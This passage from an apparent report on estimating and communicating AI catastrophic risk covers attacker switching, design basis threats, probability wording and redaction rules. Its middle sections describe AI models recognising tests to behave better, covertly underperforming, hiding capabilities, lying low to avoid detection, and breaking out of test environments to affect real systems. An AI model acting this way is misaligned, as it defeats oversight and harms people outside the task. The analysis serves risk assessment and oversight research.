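That is 1 in 20,000, a tenth of the original estimate. But suppose attackers can switch to another way of getting the model's help, one that the new filter doesn't cover and that works with probability 0.05. They had no reason to use it when the direct route worked twice as often. Now it works five times as often as the direct route, so they switch, and the calculation becomes:

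0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.00025

| Assumption | Chance of defeating the safeguards | Yearly likelihood of the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Stronger filter, attackers don't switch | 0.01 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Stronger filter, attackers switch | 0.05 | 1 in 4,000 |

The developer has halved the risk rather than cutting it to a tenth. If its tolerance is 1 in 5,000 a year, it could release the model under the simple estimate but not under the estimate that includes switching. Both estimates leave out argument error, which on the earlier figures exceeds the tolerance by itself. Strengthening the filter further would not reduce the risk until the developer dealt with the other route.

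Attackers may also give up. If the stronger filter deterred half of the groups, the chance of an attempt would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the yearly likelihood to 1 in 8,000, which is within the tolerance. So the decision depends on whether blocked attackers give up or look for another route. A developer can get some evidence on this by checking whether the people it blocks come back. It can also let its testers choose their own route, since testing only the filter would never reveal the second route.

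Some attackers who give up may turn to another company's model. The developer could then truthfully report that the risk from its own model had fallen, even though the electricity company would be no safer. In its disclosure, the developer should therefore distinguish between attackers it stopped and attackers who went elsewhere, or admit that it can't tell.

### Likelihood if someone tries

The chance of an attempt is the figure an AI developer is least qualified to estimate. Police and intelligence agencies know more about which groups want to attack a grid, and their view may change within weeks. A developer can therefore also give a conditional likelihood, which is the chance of the harm if an attempt takes place. In the grid example with switching, it is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1 in 800 for each year in which a group tries. A reader who thinks an attempt is certain can use that figure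 directly, and one who puts the chance at 0.5 can halve it to 1 in 1,600 a year.

A conditional likelihood means little unless the developer also describes the attacker. As Cox's example of the building shows, the people who try are often the ones with reason to expect success, so the figure has to apply to them and not to an average criminal. It also depends on which routes the developer considered. An invented disclosure might read:

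> If a criminal group with no expertise in electricity systems attempts this attack, we estimate a 1 in 800 chance of a week-long blackout with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The estimate assumes the group uses the easier of the two routes we examined. It does not cover state hackers or stolen copies of the model. We put the chance of an attempt in the next year at 1 in 5, but have little evidence for that figure.

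The last sentence matters because the overall risk can be large even when the conditional likelihood is small. If 80 such groups tried independently in a year, each with a 1 in 800 chance of success, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one succeeded.

### Specifying the attacker

Nuclear regulators can avoid estimating the chance of an attack by writing a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand. US federal regulations describe well-trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, know which equipment to destroy and may have help from an employee. The regulations also cover vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the number of attackers secret and tests each plant's guards with a mock assault at least once every three years.

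This approach replaces an unanswerable question with a pass-or-fail test for the plant. It also makes clear which threats the plant's owner doesn't have to handle. American plants don't have to defend against enemies of the United States, such as foreign armies, because that is the government's job.

But someone has to choose which attacker to plan for, and that choice can reflect what defenders can afford. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the commission had strengthened its design basis threat after the attacks of September 2001. The commission's staff had proposed adding certain weapons, the industry objected, and the final version omitted some of those weapons. The auditors said this made it appear that the commission had considered what the industry thought reasonable to defend against, as well as the threat itself.

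AI developers have already used a similar method to address model theft. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed the attackers that its security had to stop, including criminal groups and terrorist organisations, and excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. The method suits theft fairly well because a developer, like a nuclear plant, has a perimeter that testers can try to cross. But unlike a nuclear plant, the developer chose for itself which attackers it had to stop, and it is much less clear who is responsible for stopping the ones it excluded.

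This approach suits misuse less well. In the grid example, a developer could promise to withstand a criminal group of ten people with good general hacking skills, $1 million and six months to spend. Outside testers with the same resources could then try to get the model's help. But a public AI model has a very large number of users, whereas a power station's guards rarely if ever face a real assault. If 1,000 groups matched the description and each had a 1% chance of getting the model's help, about ten would succeed. The description would also go out of date quickly, because each new model gives ordinary criminals skills that only experts had before.

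A design basis threat is therefore a good way to describe what a developer tested, but it can't replace an estimate of likelihood. A developer that uses a design basis threat should publish the skills, money and time it assumes an attacker has, and say who is expected to stop stronger attackers.

### When the adversary may be the model

Developers also have to consider that the attacker could be the AI model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Claude Mythos Preview, divides this risk much as the grid example does. For harm to occur, a model must attempt a harmful action and succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic assessed the two parts separately, then combined them.

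Both assessments rely partly on the same tests of how well the model can act covertly, so an error in those tests could affect both. Suppose the tests suggest a 1% chance that the model attempts something harmful and a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds, for a combined chance of 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the tests are wrong and both figures are really 10%, the total rises to about 1 in 900, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the tests are wrong.

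Tests of a model's behaviour can mislead if the model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would, or if it deliberately performs badly and so hides an ability. This affects how much a developer learns from a good result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, and that a well-aligned model always passes the test.

| Chance that the test exposes a misaligned model | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
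|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 20%, because the model usually recognises the test | 4% |

In the second case the developer has learned almost nothing. Running more tests doesn't help if the model recognises all of them for the same reason.

Navaie goes further and argues that a pass may be evidence of deception. That is true only if a deceptive model is more likely to pass than an honest one. This could be the case if honest models sometimes fail by accident while a deceptive one tailors its behavior to what the testers want, so a suspiciously perfect score is worth investigating. In most cases, though, a pass is still evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems.

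Newer models seem to recognise tests more often and act on that recognition. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal activity, and another model judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for it.

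*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of how large the effect could be. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. This fell to 7% when a line in the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark of its behaviour. The same line had hardly any effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, chosen because the effect seemed likely to show there. But if the same thing happened in an official test, the developer would report a rate of misconduct about five times too low.

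The same uncertainty affects how people interpret real incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised they were being tested. Better training would reduce the risk, but models that are only better at recognising tests might be just as dangerous and make the next test less informative.

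### The claim that models can't hide much

Anthropic addressed this problem in Claim 1 of the misalignment argument in its August 2026 risk report. The claim is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on to assess and control them. Anthropic repeatedly argues that a certain kind of misconduct is unlikely because it has seen no sign of it. That inference works only if the signs would be visible, so it depends on Claim 1.

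At least five of the seven later claims depend on it to some extent:

- Claim 2, that known misalignment causes little expected harm, assumes that the misconduct Anthropic has seen isn't a small part of something hidden.
- Claims 3 and 4, about misalignment that nobody has detected, rely on the clean records of earlier models and on tests of the current ones.
- Claims 5 and 6, about stopping harm in time, assume that monitoring would reveal at least some of the model's attempts.

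Anthropic acknowledges this dependence and lists, as one of the report's limitations, the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that Anthropic also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were wrong.

The company's evidence comes mainly from tests of separate skills. Its models did poorly at reasoning without leaving a readable trace, keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at the right moments. A model would probably need to combine several of these skills to cause a catastrophe unnoticed. In April Anthropic added the argument that if earlier models had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, people would have seen warning signs, because those models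 were used so heavily. It gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs.

Anthropic also described how an unsafe model could build up the same record as a safe one. The model might decide that it must not be caught, and do nothing suspicious for many months after its release. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, because it expected that some weaker model would already have tried the strategy and visibly failed. This argument is reasonable if abilities improve gradually, but less reassuring if they improve in jumps.

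Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence for it comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise and do badly on deliberately. But a model would need to be good at hiding before it could conceal its abilities, so poor results from a series of gradually improving models are still some evidence that none has reached that point. The tests are much less useful for showing that a model hasn't already passed it.

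Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice misconduct in plain view. In the summer of 2026, the company found that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It discovered this only after an incident at OpenAI prompted a review. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

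This is evidence more about Anthropic's attention than about its models' ability to hide, since the transcripts had recorded what happened. But even a model without covert capabilities can go unnoticed if nobody reads the logs, so a developer that cites a lack of warning signs should disclose who checked the records, what share they checked, and how soon after the event.

Other recent evidence is mixed. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misconduct, since recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and written reasoning. That supports Claim 1, although an incident that left no evidence would not have been among those considered. Rein also says that developers should protect the systems that record a model's behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system. N8 Programs (2026), in *Benevolent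 Schemers and Where to Find Them*, cites an OpenAI report that its model GPT-6 Astra had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. This shows that a leading model will underperform covertly, but since OpenAI caught it, the case isn't evidence that a model can do so undetected.

The trend is less reassuring. One sign is Mythos 5.1's skill at covert side tasks. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reported on 2 December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

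Claim 1 was probably right about the models that the August report covered. But it can stop being true between one report and the next, and the models' good behaviour would not reveal the change. A developer could therefore treat it like an attempt in the grid example and publish two risk ratings, one if the claim holds and one if it doesn't, along with the probability it assigns to each case. If the second rating were "high", readers would know that the overall rating of "low" depended mostly on how much the models could hide.

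## Stating likelihood, severity and confidence so that readers understand

A developer that has estimated a likelihood still has to state it so that people outside the company understand it. For the invented grid attack, the estimated probability is 0.0015 a year, or about 1 in 680, after allowing for the chance that the developer's reasoning is wrong. Experiments suggest that most people have trouble interpreting a number that small without a comparison. They also misread words such as "unlikely", often by a wide margin.

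### How people read very small numbers

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told members of the public about a chemical plant and its chance of a serious accident. Some read that the chance was 1 in 100,000, others 1 in 1 million and others 1 in 10 million. The groups reacted in much the same way, although the highest risk was 100 times the lowest. The researchers concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell such risks apart, particularly comparisons with events at other points on the probability scale.

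A quantity can be hard to judge on its own. In an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one second-hand music dictionary offered more for a copy with 10,000 entries in perfect condition than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, because they could then tell whether 10,000 entries was a lot. Similarly, a probability of 1 in 680 is easier to judge beside a flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year and a reactor accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

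People also react differently to small probabilities. In insurance experiments published in 1993, Gary McClelland and colleagues offered cover against a loss that had a 1% chance of happening. Many people would pay nothing for it, while others would pay several times the expected loss. Homeowners without flood insurance often seem to regard a flood as too rare to think about. A developer should therefore expect some readers to treat a risk of 1 in 680 as zero and others to be alarmed by it.

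The way a developer writes a probability also affects how people read it. In 1999 David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked more than 600 women which of two medical risks was larger. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73% answered correctly, but only 56% did when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112. A hurried reader could similarly take 1 in 2,000 for a bigger risk than 1 in 680. Writing them as 5 in 10,000 and about 15 in 10,000 makes that mistake less likely.

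### Whether fear crowds out the numbers

A catastrophe may be so frightening that people ignore how likely it is. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser call this probability neglect and argue that it leads to overreaction. For example, someone afraid of a plane crash may drive instead, which is more dangerous.

The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). When students could choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, 70% took the money. When the choice was between a 1% chance of each, 65% preferred the kiss. In another experiment, the typical student would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical student would pay $1 and $18. Students seemed to care mostly that the shock could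 happen, whereas with money they also cared how likely the loss was.

A large project called Many Labs 2 repeated the kiss experiment in 2018 and found a very small effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of repeated studies. The project did not repeat the shock experiment.

Sunstein's own experiment points to a weaker effect. He asked law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the average offer rose from about $71 for a risk of 1 in 1 million to about $194 for 1 in 100,000. When he described the death as gruesome and intensely painful, the average rose from about $133 to about $241. The students who read the frightening version still responded to the probability, but less strongly. Later experiments also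 found that readers of a more emotional scenario were less sensitive to probability, and that the difference was smaller when readers saw the risk as a graph.

This evidence suggests describing the harm plainly and stating its likelihood in the same sentence. It doesn't justify hiding a severe outcome for fear that the public will panic.

### What "very unlikely" means to readers

In 1951 American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, they gave figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

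The largest test of such terms used reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences containing terms such as "very unlikely" and estimated the probability that the scientists meant. According to Budescu (2016), people in every sample gave figures much closer to 50% than the scientists had intended, so they took "very unlikely", which the IPCC uses for chances below 10%, to mean something more probable than the scientists meant.

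In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), some participants could click a link to a table defining the IPCC's probability terms, while others saw the numbers beside the words. Average agreement with the IPCC's definitions was 27% with the table and 40% with the numbers. Few people can have learned much from the table, since they clicked the link only one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues then ran a similar test with 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how much each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only words and 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. Putting the numbers in a linked table or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer made no substantial difference. People did worst on "unlikely", followed by "very unlikely", and developers need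 such terms most when they write about catastrophes.

No term in these experiments covered only probabilities as low as 1 in 680. The experiments are good evidence that writers should put numbers in the sentence, but they don't show that readers understand very small numbers. Wintle and colleagues also note that people interpret a term differently depending on its context, including how severe the outcome is. "Low" may therefore suggest one probability for a data breach and another for a pandemic.

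Two terms for the same probability can give readers different impressions of the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. Participants thought a prediction had less scientific consensus and weaker evidence behind it when scientists called the outcome "unlikely" than when they said it had "a small probability". A likely reason is that "unlikely" draws attention to the outcome not happening. A developer that wants readers to take a tail risk seriously should write, for example, "a small chance, about 15 in 10,000".

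### Two scales that tie words to numbers

The IPCC and the US intelligence community both define their terms numerically. The IPCC also has a few optional terms, which this table leaves out.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
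| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a 15% chance is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst, so a developer that uses these words has to say which scale it uses. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". Wintle and colleagues suggest this may be one reason agreement was low even when readers could see the numbers.

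*AIS terminology proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that AI safety researchers use the IPCC's terms by default, especially when they discuss risk in public. Those terms would work well for a statement such as "our next model is likely to cross this capability threshold", but not for tail risks, because nearly all of them would fall under the lowest term. They would also nearly all get the lowest score in Britain's risk register, and the intelligence scale has no term below 1%. A developer could add terms below 1%, each covering a factor of ten, but printing the number is simpler because readers would have to learn the new terms.

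### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

The IPCC rates its confidence on a separate scale with five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on how much good evidence there is and how consistent it is. They normally give a likelihood only if their confidence is high enough. American intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a phrase such as "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

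When AI developers say they are "confident" in a claim, they can mean that it is probably true or that the evidence for it is good. In the 2025 pilot report, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk of sabotage as very low and wrote that they were "moderately confident" that the model Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. If this means a probability of about 75%, there was about a 25% chance that the model had such goals, and the low rating depends heavily on its inability to act on them. If it means that the evidence was only moderately good, the chance could be much smaller.

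The IPCC describes some low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes without giving a probability. In its 2021 report on climate science, it projected that under very high emissions the sea would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. A coastal planner learns from this how bad the outcome could be and what would cause it. But "cannot be ruled out" is true of both a 1 in 20 chance and a 1 in 1 million chance, so adding an upper bound on the probability, even a loose one, would help.

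Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, and by less than a vague verbal warning that the figure was uncertain.

### Anthropic's four ratings

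Anthropic rated four risks in its February 2026 report. The last column of this table adds what Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the report about how likely or severe each risk is.

| Risk | Rating | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" | Potential impact nearly as big as that of the other risks |
| Automated research | "Very low" | No consensus on a likelihood; the stakes could be a multiple of those of the other risks |
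| Known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Past attacks have been rare, with limited casualties |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The whole sequence of events is "highly unlikely"; damage could far exceed that of COVID-19 |

Anthropic does not give a probability or time period for these ratings in either its summary table or its overall assessments of the four risks. Readers can see that Anthropic considers novel weapons the greatest of the four risks, but not by how much. Suppose an attack with a novel weapon would kill 20 million people. The expected harm is 20,000 deaths a year if "low" means 1 in 1,000 a year, but only 20 deaths a year if it means 1 in 1 million.

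It is also unclear whether Anthropic is rating likelihood or expected harm. If it is rating likelihood, automated research could have the lowest rating and still have the highest expected harm, because the potential harm is so much greater. "Substantial uncertainty" is ambiguous too. It might mean the true risk could be twice the estimate or a thousand times it, and a regulator would probably respond differently to each.

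Anthropic tells readers more about severity than about likelihood. It compares novel weapons with COVID-19 and cites estimates of the pandemic's toll, including 7 to 13 million excess deaths and about $16 trillion in harm to the United States alone. The ratings don't give readers a comparable sense of likelihood.

A rating that covers a wide range of risk can also hide changes within that range. In April, Anthropic assessed the overall misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low" but higher than for its earlier models. Readers could not have seen the increase from the rating alone, and even with the comparison they cannot tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

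Even without a consensus on the likelihood of the risk from automated research, Anthropic could have given a range. If its staff's estimates ran from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 a year, for example, it could have published both ends and explained why people disagreed. An outside review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

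Anthropic does use numbers for narrower questions, such as how often jailbreaks will be publicly available. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks covering a whole field of dangerous biology would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. In February, it reported that it knew of none over the previous six months or more, although it had been slower than it hoped to fix the ones it found privately. Because the prediction specified a number and a time period, Anthropic could check it and tell readers the result.

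Verbal ratings are harder to interpret when an argument combines several of them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, treats Anthropic's argument as a product of terms that are rated only in words. On the American intelligence scale, the "very unlikely" chance of severe, undetected misalignment would be 5% to 20%. If the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work, and this means "likely", they fail 20% to 45% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 1% to 9% chance of unmitigated harm, assuming that a misaligned model would try to cause it. Anthropic almost certainly means a smaller chance, but readers have to guess how much smaller.

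### Over what period

A likelihood is hard to interpret without the period it covers. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, but the name leads some people to think that after one such flood they are safe for a century. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

The period over which a risk is stated also affects what people say they will do. In 1978 Paul Slovic and colleagues told one group that the chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and told another that the chance over a lifetime of driving was about 1 in 100. These are roughly the same risk, since people make about 40,000 trips in a lifetime. In the first group, 10% said they would use their seat belts more, compared with 39% in the second.

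A developer could therefore make the grid attack seem more or less alarming without changing the estimate, by describing the risk as 1 in 8,000 a month, 15 in 10,000 a year or 1.5% in a decade. The figure for a decade is the least reliable because it assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, which is doubtful when new models appear every few months. Over five years, the risk is about 0.75% if the yearly chance stays constant, 4.6% if it doubles every year as models improve, and 0.3% if it halves every year because grid operators strengthen their defences.

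It is safer to give the likelihood for one year and explain what would change it. The developer also has to say whether the estimate covers only its current models or any model it might release that year. An estimate that covers only current models may be out of date within weeks.

### Ladders, curves and matrices

Kunreuther and colleagues found that readers need reference points, and a comparison ladder provides them by listing risks in order of likelihood. A ladder for the grid scenario might look like this.

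| Event | Chances in 10,000 per year |
|---|---|
| A 100-year flood at a given place | 100 |
| The invented grid attack, including argument error | 15 |
| The invented grid attack, without argument error | 5 |
| British guideline: the most to accept for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 2 |
| American benchmark: the most to accept for severe core damage at one reactor | 1 |

A developer that shows its risk on a ladder, a chart that ranks risks by size, can influence readers by choosing which other risks to include. In 1994, Peter Sandman and colleagues showed people the same level of radon or asbestos at different heights on a ladder, and people judged it more threatening when it was near the top. If all developers used the same comparisons, none could choose the ones that made its own risk look small. A ladder can also make a guess look as reliable as a measurement. Hydrologists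 can base a flood estimate on decades of river records, but nobody has comparable records for the grid attack.

A ladder shows how likely an event is but not how bad it could get. Engineers show both by plotting a curve of frequency against deaths. Each point on the curve gives the yearly chance of an event that kills at least that many people. Suppose grid attacks ten times as harmful are a tenth as likely. The yearly chance of an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people would be 15 in 10,000, falling to 1.5 in 10,000 for more than 500 people and 0.15 in 10,000 for more than 5,000.

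Regulators can draw their limits on the same graph. Dutch limits for industrial sites have required an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely, because people worry more about a single large disaster than about many small ones with the same total deaths. These curves suit specialists, but the public may struggle with them because each step along the axes usually multiplies the value by ten, so a developer might give the public only three or four points from the curve. A developer should also show a band of uncertainty around the curve. The summary of the 1975 nuclear study drew its disputed estimates for reactors as neatly as the historical records of fires and air crashes.

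Many organisations prefer a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands, usually coloured from green to red. In 2008 Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose one likelihood band ends at 1 in 1,000 a year, and a single severity band covers both 60 and 900 deaths. The matrix will then rank a hazard with a 1 in 900 annual chance of killing 60 people above one with a 1 in 1,100 chance of killing 900, although the expected harm from the second is about twelve times greater.

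Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when the more severe risks are also less likely. Most lists of catastrophic risks fit this pattern, so the flaw is serious here. A committee can still use a matrix to decide quickly what to discuss first, as long as it doesn't use the matrix to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

### One sentence rewritten

Suppose the developer in the invented grid example writes: "The risk that criminals use our model to attack an electricity grid is low." Here is a fuller version, also invented:

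> We estimate about a 15 in 10,000 chance that, within twelve months of publication, a criminal group with no expertise in electricity systems will use one of our current models to black out most of a region for at least a week, leaving more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The chance could plausibly be as low as 6 or as high as 105 in 10,000. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have little evidence about how many groups would try. Our main assumption is that our reasoning has a 5% chance of being wrong and that, if it is, the attack has a 2% chance of happening. For comparison, a given place has a 100 in 10,000 chance of a 100-year flood each year. Britain's workplace safety regulator would accept at most a 2 in 10,000 chance of an industrial accident that killed 50 or more people.

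The range comes from changing only the 2%, to 0.2% or 20%. The full uncertainty is therefore wider, and the developer should say so beside the calculation. The British comparison is slightly unfair to the developer, because the regulator counts only deaths and the scenario also includes serious injuries. Even so, the estimate is about seven times the British figure, which a reader could not have guessed from "low", and the developer now has to explain why it released the model anyway.

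The full statement is too long for a summary table, but the table should still include "15 in 10,000 a year", since most readers will probably not follow a link to find the number.

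## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

An expert checking the rewritten grid statement would need details it leaves out, such as how testers tried to get past the filters, which attempts worked and what equipment the attack would exploit. A criminal group would find the same details useful, so the developer has to decide whether to publish each one, show it only to trusted reviewers or give it only to a government.

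### Reasons to withhold

A developer may withhold a detail because it could help someone cause harm, a risk the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. It may also do so because the detail could help a competitor or give someone grounds to sue. Withholding a detail for the first reason protects the public, while doing so for the other two mainly protects the company. If a developer writes only "redacted", readers can't tell which reason applies.

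A developer can look for an information hazard by asking how publication would change its own estimate. In the invented grid example, attackers who switch to a second route defeat the safeguards with probability 0.05, which gives a yearly likelihood of 1 in 4,000. Suppose a published description of that route let less skilled groups use it too, and raised the probability to 0.2:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.001

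The likelihood would be four times higher, at 1 in 1,000. Publishing what the filter cost to build would not change the likelihood. Some details are harder to classify. For example, a training method that competitors want to copy could also help a careless developer build a dangerous model sooner.

Secrecy can also make a safeguard worse. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how the system works, and cryptographers now publish their designs so that others can find the flaws. A filter that works only while outsiders don't understand it may fail if an employee who does understand it leaves for another job. This is a good reason to publish how a safeguard works in general, but it does little to justify publishing a way around it that still works.

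Withholding a detail can also keep it from people who need it. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers and health agencies had good reasons to see the methods, but officials struggled to set up a way to share them privately. The scientists revised the papers, and in March 2012 the board voted to support publication.

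### Public and secret versions of one assessment

Governments often handle this problem by writing the same assessment at several levels of detail. In Britain, local emergency planners can see more of the classified assessment behind the National Risk Register than the public can. A hospital can learn from the register how bad an attack might be without learning how to carry one out. But in 2021 a House of Lords committee complained that unnecessary secrecy was harming the country's preparations, and the 2023 register included more of the classified assessment.

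The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise publishes only a general version of its design basis threat, the description of the attackers that a plant must withstand. To see the details, a person needs a work-related reason and usually a background check. The commission also reports to Congress each year on its mock attacks. In the public version, it has given the number of exercises and how many the guards failed, without identifying the plants. Nobody could plan an attack with those figures, but they give readers some idea of how well the guards perform. AI developers could report tests of their filters in the same way.

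In both countries, people outside the organisation that has to manage the risk can see the full version. A secret version is much less reassuring if only people who work for the developer can see it.

### What the AI rules allow

Under California's SB 53, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction, but an investigator could later compare the two versions.

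Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents, although developers often hold other companies' information under non-disclosure agreements. A developer might therefore have to choose between submitting a full confidential filing and honoring such an agreement.

The public learns less about risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to know, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure, according to the California State Assembly. The change makes it harder for outsiders to assess the risk of sabotage by a model, because a model that interfered with safety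 research would probably do so inside the company. The public now has to rely on the office to notice a weak assessment, and the office may see only a summary.

The European Union's regulator receives much more information. Developers who follow the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) give the AI Office their full report by the time they release a model. They may redact it only if national security laws require them to. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version with its main justification.

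An official in Brussels could have the complete argument for releasing a model while the public, including electricity companies, has only a few paragraphs. Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

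Anthropic's policy has more detailed rules about what readers can see. The company discloses every redaction in a public risk report and aims to justify each one briefly, although it warns that many justifications will be very general. It lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting. At least 200 employees see the full report.

When Anthropic commissions an external review under this policy, it removes only what it must to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. The reviewers publish their findings and answer four questions about the redactions:

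- What kinds of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Do the reviewers agree with the reasons it gave?
- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Do any of them matter to the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

The last answer is probably the most useful to outsiders because it shows whether the hidden text affects a disputed conclusion.

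Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving readers of the public version unable to meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The test sensibly depends on what readers can judge rather than how much text is missing, since omitting one number could matter more than omitting fifty pages of code.

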